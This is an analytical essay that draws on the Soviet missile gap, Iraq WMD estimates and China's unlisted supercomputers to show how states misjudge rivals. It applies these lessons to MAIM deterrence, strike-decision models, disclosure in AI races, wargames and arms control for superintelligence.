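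The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In a 1957 interview published by Time, he proposed a "peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match". In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes him telling his son that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The boast was easy to believe because the tests and Sputnik were real, much as R1's real quality later made DeepSeek's cost figure more persuasive.

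The table gives the American estimates of Soviet launchers ready to fire. The figures come from Bird and Bird, from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
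| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 (that month) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | 50 | 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

The figure of four comes from analysis done later in the 1960s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes it to the 1961 estimate, but the agencies put the number at 10 to 25 at the time.

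### Why the error lasted

Analysts had reasons to doubt the large numbers well before 1961. By August 1958 the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs, while an American manufacturer thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. A panel of experts expected another 20 to 30 tests by July 1959, but only 15 took place. American experience suggested that 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to miss. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst at the National Security Agency, describes a joint group that reviewed the Air Force's evidence in early 1960 and concluded that the only operational launch site was the test range at Tyuratam.

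The CIA's estimate for mid-1961 nevertheless hardly changed between February and August 1960. One reason, according to the agency's history, was that the estimators had concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment couldn't show that there was none. They had a point, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country and nobody was sure what a finished site would look like. But under a rule like that, missing evidence has no weight, however hard people have looked.

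A rough calculation shows how much weight the failure to find launch complexes deserved. The complexes that satellites later found had about eight launchers each, so 150 launchers would have meant about 19 complexes. If the Americans had good photographs of only a tenth of the likely areas, and the complexes were scattered evenly, they would have missed all 19 about 14% of the time. If there were hardly any complexes, they would almost always have found none. Finding none was therefore about seven times as likely if the Soviet force was tiny as if it had 150 launchers, provided analysts would have recognised a complex in a photograph.

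The first successful flight of the American Corona satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half of the likely areas. They had confirmed three complexes, all still under construction, and suspected two more. If there had been 19 complexes, the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been about 3%. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax.

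The agencies were right that the Soviet missile worked, but they wrongly assumed that a country with a working missile would build hundreds of them. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few while they developed a smaller one. A country can likewise test an AI chip successfully and still have only a small supply.

The Air Force still dissented in September 1961, partly because "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a weak state that wanted to look strong might have behaved just as aggressively, in which case the policy was no evidence either way.

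The September estimate is otherwise a good model of how to give a range. The low end, 10 launchers, allowed for the Soviets being able to fire only from the test range and one other complex. The high end, 25, allowed for a few complexes that the satellites had missed. For mid-1963, the agencies got the high end by adding 12 new complexes of eight launchers to the 25 launchers, and the low end by adding eight complexes to the 10. The true number, 91, fell inside that range. The agencies also expected little growth until the smaller missile was ready, probably in late 1962, so its test flights would be a sign that growth was coming.

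Analysts had read a trend into one surprise, Sputnik, and they could have made the same mistake with the good news of 1961. Someone who concluded from four launchers that the Soviets weren't serious about missiles would soon have been wrong, since a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

### Iraq before 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies claimed that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons (The World, 2012), but Iraq had already got rid of most of them. Passages from the CIA's later review, published by Time, describe how Iraqi leaders panicked when international inspections proved more intrusive than expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they hadn't declared, along with the evidence, so they had little proof when they later told the truth.

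Iraq's history of lying made suspicion reasonable, but analysts didn't seriously consider that its behaviour might have changed. According to the review, as quoted by PJ Media (2012), Iraqi statements had become mostly true by late 1995. Iraq's genuine but clumsy moves towards openness seemed to confirm that it could conceal things. According to OODA Loop, even Iraqi messages about complying with inspectors looked to American analysts like orders to hide weapons.

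Suppose an analyst starts 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. An Iraq that is hiding them has an 80% chance of fooling any one inspection, while a disarmed Iraq always passes. Each empty inspection then multiplies the odds by 0.8, so after ten the analyst should be only 49% sure. An analyst who takes each empty inspection as proof of skilful hiding stays at 90% or goes higher. But the calculation assumes that the inspections are independent. If one trick would fool all ten, they provide little more evidence than a single inspection.

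Someone who suspects DeepSeek of lying about its chips should be able to say what an honest DeepSeek would do differently. If an honest DeepSeek would publish the same report and give the same answers, neither is evidence of lying, and only outside evidence such as customs records can help. It is just as easy in computing to make the opposite mistake and read silence as weakness.

### China's unlisted supercomputers

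The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a standard set of equations, a test called Linpack. Owners choose whether to submit a result. Chinese machines led the list until 2017, but China then stopped submitting its fastest ones, and Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates its last Linpack result to 2019. The United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List in 2019 and 2021, which gave them a good reason to avoid attention. In late 2025 American machines held the top three places, so someone who read only the list might have thought that China had fallen far behind.

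Chinese researchers kept publishing scientific papers about calculations they had done on the missing machines. A team that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, in 2021 had used a new Sunway machine with about 42 million processor cores. Outsiders could use such details to estimate a machine's peak speed:

peak speed = number of cores × clock speed × calculations per core in each clock cycle.

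LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, shows how well this works, because it later appeared on the list. Its 13.8 million cores run at 1.55 billion cycles a second, and its listed peak implies 128 calculations per core per cycle, for a total of 2.74 exaflops, or 2.74 billion billion calculations a second. The other machines in the top ten reached between 51% and 82% of their peaks on Linpack, so an outsider who knew only LineShine's design could have estimated its Linpack result at 1.4 to 2.2 exaflops.

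In June 2026 LineShine entered the list at number one with 2.198 exaflops, at the top of that range and more than 20% ahead of the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500 (2026). The earlier Chinese claim of 2 exaflops, which Jon Peddie Research had treated as unverified, was slightly too low. LineShine was still first in the newest list, dated 16 November, and TOP500 notes that no other big Chinese system had appeared.

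The missing Chinese machines aren't good evidence of a giant secret project either, because many American owners don't submit results. The Next Platform (2025) names a centre at the University of Illinois as one of them. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that most of the big American cloud companies don't take part, and that researchers think xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the cloud companies took part.

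LineShine is also weak evidence about China's AI capability, since it has no GPUs. It reached 7.92 exaflops on a version of the test that uses less precise arithmetic, closer to what AI needs. That is the peak speed of about 8,000 H100s, or 0.3% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, though H100s would also fall short of their peak in practice. LineShine's first place is good evidence that China can design a fast processor and link many of them together, but not that China is starting to lead in AI computing.

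### Readers who want a high or a low figure

Users can distort an estimate without changing its numbers. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared them with how many the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association points out that the two figures were not comparable. An AI analyst would make the same mistake by comparing the most chips Huawei could produce with the number Nvidia expects to sell.

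Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president in 1960, thought the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. He had heard this from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a Soviet threat. The CIA's director had the claim checked. The investigators found nothing to support it and thought Lanphier's sources might have counted tests of shorter-range missiles. John Kennedy also preferred the Air Force's numbers to those the Eisenhower administration gave him.

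To be careful, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested whether their conclusions would still hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. But the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, so RAND saw mainly the Air Force's figures and didn't know that some agencies expected only 50 missiles. Testing a conclusion against a range of estimates doesn't help if the lowest ones have been withheld.

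A source's motive is a reason to check its figures, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. The Air Force gained from a high estimate because it wanted money for bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, gained from a low one. The Army and Navy figures came closest to the truth, but others dismissed them, partly because of this motive and partly because the Navy had once refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

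Before the Iraq war, the distortion happened when the CIA turned a secret estimate into a public one. It released the public version in October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two versions and found "striking differences". A Senate inquiry also criticised the CIA for leaving out caveats that were in the secret version.

An analyst can put the conditions in the same sentence as the numbers, though no wording can stop a reader from quoting only the top of a range. For China's chips, the sentence might read: "China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but only 2.2 million if smuggling and foreign rentals are at the bottom of their likely ranges, and 4.5 million if both are at the top." The analyst could add that the total would rise by about 600,000 if Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and that American data on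 who rents chips in Southeast Asia could raise or lower it.

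## Testing whether deterrence can work when projects are hidden

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to it. Under MAIM, a state that overestimated a rival's progress could end up attacking that rival. American agencies made a similar error about Soviet missiles, and the United States rushed to close a gap that didn't exist.

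### What MAIM requires states to see

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that only one state will have superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They think such a state could invent weapons fast enough to dominate all the others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces. Rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would have reason to stop it beforehand. Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

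States begin by spying on each other's projects. A state that sees something alarming can interfere secretly, then openly, then launch military strikes, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The early steps show that the state is serious while its rival can still back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe states will do this anyway and want to make it safer, for example by having states say in advance which projects they would not tolerate.

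The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither side dared launch nuclear weapons because the other would strike back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list what made that balance hold, including an unmistakable trigger and the ability to see an attack coming. The trigger was a launch, not the possession of missiles, so the CIA could overestimate Soviet launchers almost fortyfold without causing a war. MAIM's trigger is the development of a technology, so misjudging a rival's progress matters much more.

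A state following MAIM has to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI work early enough to act. Its rival also has to believe that the state can do this, because a developer who expects to go unnoticed has little to fear.

### Arnold's four objections

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe rivals' AI projects this well. He raises four objections in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

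Monitors may be tracking the wrong indicators. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on computing power, chips and data centres, and that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which he says took far less money and infrastructure than American models. The gap is smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek's published costs left out its earlier research, but a monitor who inferred ability from computing power could still be badly wrong. Arnold would also track talent and energy.

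Chip counts can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Officials could soon face a similar question if Beijing lets in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because they would have to decide whether it was seeking dominance or helping ByteDance.

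Arnold also worries about speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "fast takeoff" in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. Spies and diplomats couldn't keep up. A state that fears such a jump can wait for better information or attack at once, and waiting looks worse if it thinks its rival is making the same calculation. Arnold warns of a spiral in which each side wants to strike first because it expects the other to.

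Development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He considers American laboratories' security lax, so China can probably monitor its rival more easily than the United States can. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are probably harder for spies to get into. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI tools could help with verification if development becomes less centralised. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

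Finally, spying can cause escalation. An agent who can see how far a project has got can often steal from it too, and the victim can't easily tell whether the agent came to observe or to steal. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. Nobody knows whether Washington and Beijing would accept spying on their laboratories for the sake of stability. If they respond with tighter secrecy, each will see less of the other's progress.

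Arnold adds that a state would have good reason to fake weakness. China might plant information that its AI is worse than it really is, because a project that looks harmless is less likely to be sabotaged. States already have reason to feign weakness to avoid export bans, but under MAIM the penalty for looking strong would be harsher, an attack. This would also make honest statements harder to believe. When Ren Zhengfei said in 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind, analysts already had to allow for his interest in looser export controls. Under MAIM they would also have to allow for his fear of sabotage. American developers would be under the same pressure. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview before it was willing to sell the model, and a company that feared attack might have kept quiet.

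### Where to draw the line

Seeing everything a rival does wouldn't help a state that didn't know what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, because a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the red line Hendrycks proposes, which is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error, because it is about the last point at which a rival could still react. An earlier line is hard to place because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, and even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools.

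Abecassis also says the argument is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect it.

He suggests moving the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip factories are hard to hide. Counting the chips is more difficult, as the estimates of smuggled and rented ones show. A limit low enough to be safe would also stop a lot of harmless AI.

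Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and sees no obvious threshold for an attack. The three also argue that a credible threat may not deter a state, because giving up its programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme to sabotage.

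Their last argument is stronger if projects can be hidden. Suppose a state thinks it has a 40% chance of finishing its project unnoticed. If it continues and is caught, it loses only the project, which it would also have given up by stopping. The threat therefore deters the state only if it would lose more than the project when caught. That means attacks on more than the AI programme, and a greater risk of war.

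### When a state would strike

A simple model shows how good a state's intelligence has to be. Let p be the probability that a rival is about to achieve a breakthrough, A the cost of striking by mistake and D the cost of doing nothing when the breakthrough is real. A strike costs A only if the rival was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Waiting has an expected cost of p × D. The state strikes when waiting is worse, which is when

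p > A ÷ (A + D).

If D is ten times A, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

Suppose the state initially gives the rival a 5% chance of being close to a breakthrough. Its intelligence services raise the alarm in 80% of cases where a breakthrough is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, 50 rivals would be close and 950 would not. The services would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and miss 10 breakthroughs. After an alarm, the chance that the breakthrough is real is 40 in 135, or about 30%. This is well above the threshold, so the state strikes, and about 70% of its strikes hit a rival that wasn't close to a breakthrough.

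Striking would still do the state less harm than never striking. If each mistaken strike counts as 1 unit of harm to the state and each missed breakthrough as 10, striking at every alarm results in 195 units over the 1,000 cases, while never striking results in 500. A state can thus follow its interests carefully and still attack mostly harmless projects. For most alarms to be correct, its intelligence services would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

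If the rival hides its work well enough to halve detection, the services catch 20 of the 50 breakthroughs and miss 30. The chance that a breakthrough has happened when there is no alarm rises from about 1.2% to 3.4%. The chance that an alarm is correct falls to about 17%, because 95 alarms are still false and only 20 are now real. The table shows what the state does as its fear of inaction grows.

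| D compared with A | Strike threshold | Alarm, good detection (30%) | Quiet, good detection (1.2%) | Alarm, detection halved (17%) | Quiet, detection halved (3.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3 times | 25% | Strike | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10 times | 9% | Strike | Wait | Strike | Wait |
| 50 times | 2% | Strike | Wait | Strike | Strike |
| 100 times | 1% | Strike | Strike | Strike | Strike |

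Concealment protects the rival in the second row because the state no longer trusts its alarms enough to act on them. In the fourth row, concealment backfires because the state attacks even though it has seen nothing. A rival deciding whether to hide a project would therefore need to know how frightened the state is, which is also hard to observe.

The last row is awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the stakes as total, with the loser facing domination or destruction, which implies an enormous D. But if D is a hundred times A, the state strikes no matter what its intelligence services report, so a rival can't avoid attack by being innocent. MAIM can be stable only if states have enough to lose from a mistaken strike that they wait for good evidence.

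The initial 5% also matters. Suppose it were 20%, perhaps because AI had visibly started to speed up research, and D were ten times A. A quiet reading would lower the probability to about 5% with good detection, so the state would wait, but only to 14% with detection halved, so it would strike.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often intelligence services would detect an AI breakthrough, because no state has come close to the kind that MAIM concerns. But the invasion of Iraq shows that a government can go to war over weapons that mostly no longer exist.

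### What the model leaves out

In the model, a justified strike does the attacker no harm, but in practice the victim may retaliate whether or not the alarm was correct. If the attacker loses A either way, it should strike only when p is above A ÷ D. This makes little difference when A is a tenth of D, but severe retaliation raises A. If A is a third of D, the threshold is 33% and a single alarm no longer justifies an attack. If A is as large as D, the attacker never strikes.

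China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so A could be very large. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless activity in the other. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it were evident that a rival's AI was improving itself. That would be harder to establish than the presence of missiles in Cuba.

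Sabotage may also fail or only delay a project. If a strike removes a fifth of the harm, the threshold for striking rises from 9% to 33%, and the state waits even after an alarm. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects without halting either. He admits the sample is limited, and players in a game don't face real consequences.

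The model also assumes that the state looks only once. If a second reading had errors independent of the first, another alarm would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, and a quiet reading would lower it to 8.6%, just under the threshold. A state with time for a second look should therefore usually take it, though false evidence planted by the rival may distort both readings. A state that strikes at the first alarm does worse the more often it looks. With monthly readings and a 10% false alarm rate, it has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if its rival is doing nothing dangerous.

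The model also treats the rival as passive, but a real rival might strike first, hide more after a near miss, or offer to explain what it is doing. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret attacks could lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because a state may not know that its own systems are already compromised.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing mainly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are problems of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is largely right. A government that feared a rival's AI would spy on that rival and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed a doctrine, and the strike model does not include one.

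MAIM could still make things worse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage done in self-defence, which lowers A in the model. If A falls by half, the threshold drops from 9% to 4.8%, and a state with no intelligence would attack based only on its initial estimate of 5%. An openly declared threat also gives developers a new reason to hide. On the other hand, talking about red lines could prevent some misunderstandings. Nobody has good evidence on whether this benefit outweighs the harms.

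They reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to respond. Abecassis thought the recursion could be much faster. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney expects that a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to notice. He argues that China might miss a takeoff that was too fast, and that the United States might never gain a decisive lead from one that was too slow.

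But those months start when the recursion does, and a rival may not learn of it until much later. China's prototype lithography machine stayed out of the news for most of a year. Intelligence services learn more than journalists do, and they would presumably look hard for a recursion. But if the recursion took six months and they needed five to recognise it, only one month would remain for the gradual steps that are supposed to make MAIM safe.

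Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of NATO countries, which don't say exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft flying near them.

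These examples involve acts that the defender would notice, such as a blackout or a jet that shows up on radar. Uncertainty about the response can make an attacker cautious then, but a hidden research project may go undetected and draw no response. The grid example is also weak evidence of deterrence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Vague red lines probably work better on projects that a state can't hide, such as a very large new data centre.

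Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, and no similar measure exists for AI, which Rendall and colleagues say "escapes easy counting". Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The comparison shows that a powerful state may attack a weaker one's programme, which few critics of MAIM deny.

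The defenders have a good argument for gradual steps. A state that isn't sure what it has seen can start with a mild response, such as demanding an explanation, and learn from the reaction. But mild responses are not automatically safer to use on weak evidence. A response with a tenth of the downside of a full strike that also prevents a tenth as much harm has the same 9% threshold. Early steps help if they reduce the downside much more than they reduce the benefit, or if the reaction to them is informative.

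Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival refuses to be open and hardens its project against attack, other states will have ample confirmation of its intentions. But an American laboratory might strengthen its security to stop thieves from copying its models, and a Chinese one might refuse inspections to protect a smuggled stock of chips. Developers that are not seeking dominance would often do both, so these actions are only modest evidence of a bid for it. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want laboratories to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing, which would make the models easier to steal.

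Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful. Delaney sets a modest test for success, a delay of at least six months in American AI development. He puts the chance that China will expect to be disempowered by American superintelligence at about 70%, the chance that it will then act at about 60%, and the chance that the United States will then back down at about 60%. Together these give roughly 25%. The three estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising or lowering all of them by ten points changes the result to 39% or 15%. Delaney acknowledges that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might track American progress accurately and still not be alarmed.

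### Making a missed warning less costly

In the model, better intelligence makes strikes less likely, and so does reducing the harm a rival's breakthrough would cause. When D falls from ten times A to twice A, the threshold rises from 9% to 33%, and the state no longer strikes after a single alarm, even though its intelligence hasn't improved.

Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have moved in this direction. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure resilient enough to withstand a difficult transition to more powerful AI without slowing its own progress.

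This approach requires less from intelligence services, but it assumes that preparation can limit the damage. If the first state to develop superintelligence could dominate everyone else, D would remain huge whatever its rivals had built. Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to doubt that one state could gain such dominance. The gap between American and Chinese models has so far been months, China could probably steal a leading model, and states may be able to protect their nuclear forces from AI-enabled attack. A government that finds these reasons convincing can wait for a second reading.

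## Choosing what to disclose and verify

In the strike model, a state with better intelligence attacks fewer harmless projects, so rivals might prevent some mistaken attacks by telling each other more about their AI work. They could, for example, declare their data centres or let outsiders test their models. But disclosure can also show both sides that the race is close, which may tempt them to cut corners on safety, and it can give away secrets that neither side needed to share.

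### Races in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

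With two teams, the safety level depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose µ ÷ (2 × enmity). Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but also makes a disaster more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, and at this level the two effects balance.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + enmity). Weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.
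- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead ÷ enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because with any more safety its rival would find it worthwhile to overtake.

No safety level can exceed 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
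|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest when no developer knows how strong anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his coauthors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that position, since nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Today's developers know a good deal about their own strength, so they must choose whether to share what they know or keep it private. Sharing is safer only in the fourth of the five rows, where rivals care less about losing and skill matters little. In the other four, it makes no difference or adds risk.

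Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected that in this model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas research involves luck. In their version, with two states, a state wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of races if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10. Sharing information now has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. Emery-Xu and his coauthors found that sharing is riskier than privacy only when m is high.

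During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The United States pressed on, partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. Germany was far behind, so knowing the truth would have calmed the race. If Germany had been nearly level, the truth might have made the Americans more reckless.

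It is hard to say which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and his coauthors expect a high m when a new technology builds on an existing one and a low m when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Training a larger language model is closer to the first case, but a developer might still need a new idea to reach superintelligence. Neither model has been tested on real races. Both also cover only the risk of accidents, not war, and a disclosure that makes an accident more likely could also make a mistaken attack less likely.

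Rivals might also trade information for restraint. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, the deal prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard, so they would need a fair idea of the gap before signing.

### Whether a faster race would be a safer one

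*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on whether speed or uncertainty is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives is the most dangerous, because states can't tell what their rivals can do or what they would not tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing use and details of new models.

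Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports speed. American estimates of Soviet missiles improved during the Cold War when satellites began photographing the sites, which didn't require anyone to build missiles faster. A quick race in secret would be shorter, but rivals would know just as little about each other's capabilities. Kreps also concedes that a state may lose by opening up if its rival doesn't.

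Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is the problem. He says companies sometimes used to hold finished models for many months, while outside testing now often lasts days or weeks. He and Kreps disagree partly about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time for miscalculation. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period is nearly over and there is little reason to hurry through it.

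Knowing what a rival can do doesn't reveal what it wants. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. It could make public promises, for example, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its models. But it may have less reason to keep a promise once it is far stronger, and a new government may not feel bound by it. They think reassurance is hardest when everyone is certain that America will get such a lead, and more feasible when rivals doubt it. If so, full openness about a lead that was becoming decisive would make reassurance harder.

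### What players did in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and rival technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep either choice secret. All teams make their choices before seeing what the others have done. A facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice.

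In the games, most teams behaved well in public and underhandedly in private. Stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one team with strong research secretly broke it. The best outcomes came when teams built trust early and agreed on rigorous checks.

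The game's designers also ran the sessions, recalled what happened and wrote it up, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43. Many players worked in AI or AI governance, or were training to, so they arrived with views about AI races. The facilitator invited cheating by asking each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into verification, so the lesson that verification helps comes partly from the rules. No one compared games played openly with games played in secret. The sessions can help find ways an agreement might fail, but they can't show how often one would.

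### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limits that would save them money. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, or its rival won't trust the agreement. But if monitoring reveals so much that it endangers the state, the state may prefer an arms race. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns which weapons are there.

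*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this to AI, using later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Inspections reveal the most when military and civilian uses look alike and when a technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a narrow ban on building superintelligence, because such a project would need the very largest data centres, which a state could keep separate from the chips its military uses. They admit this would be harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

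In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry a verifiable mark or to run on separate hardware. Inspectors could then leave civilian systems alone. The rule would be hard to enforce on armies that use ordinary commercial models, as China's army does with DeepSeek in military healthcare.

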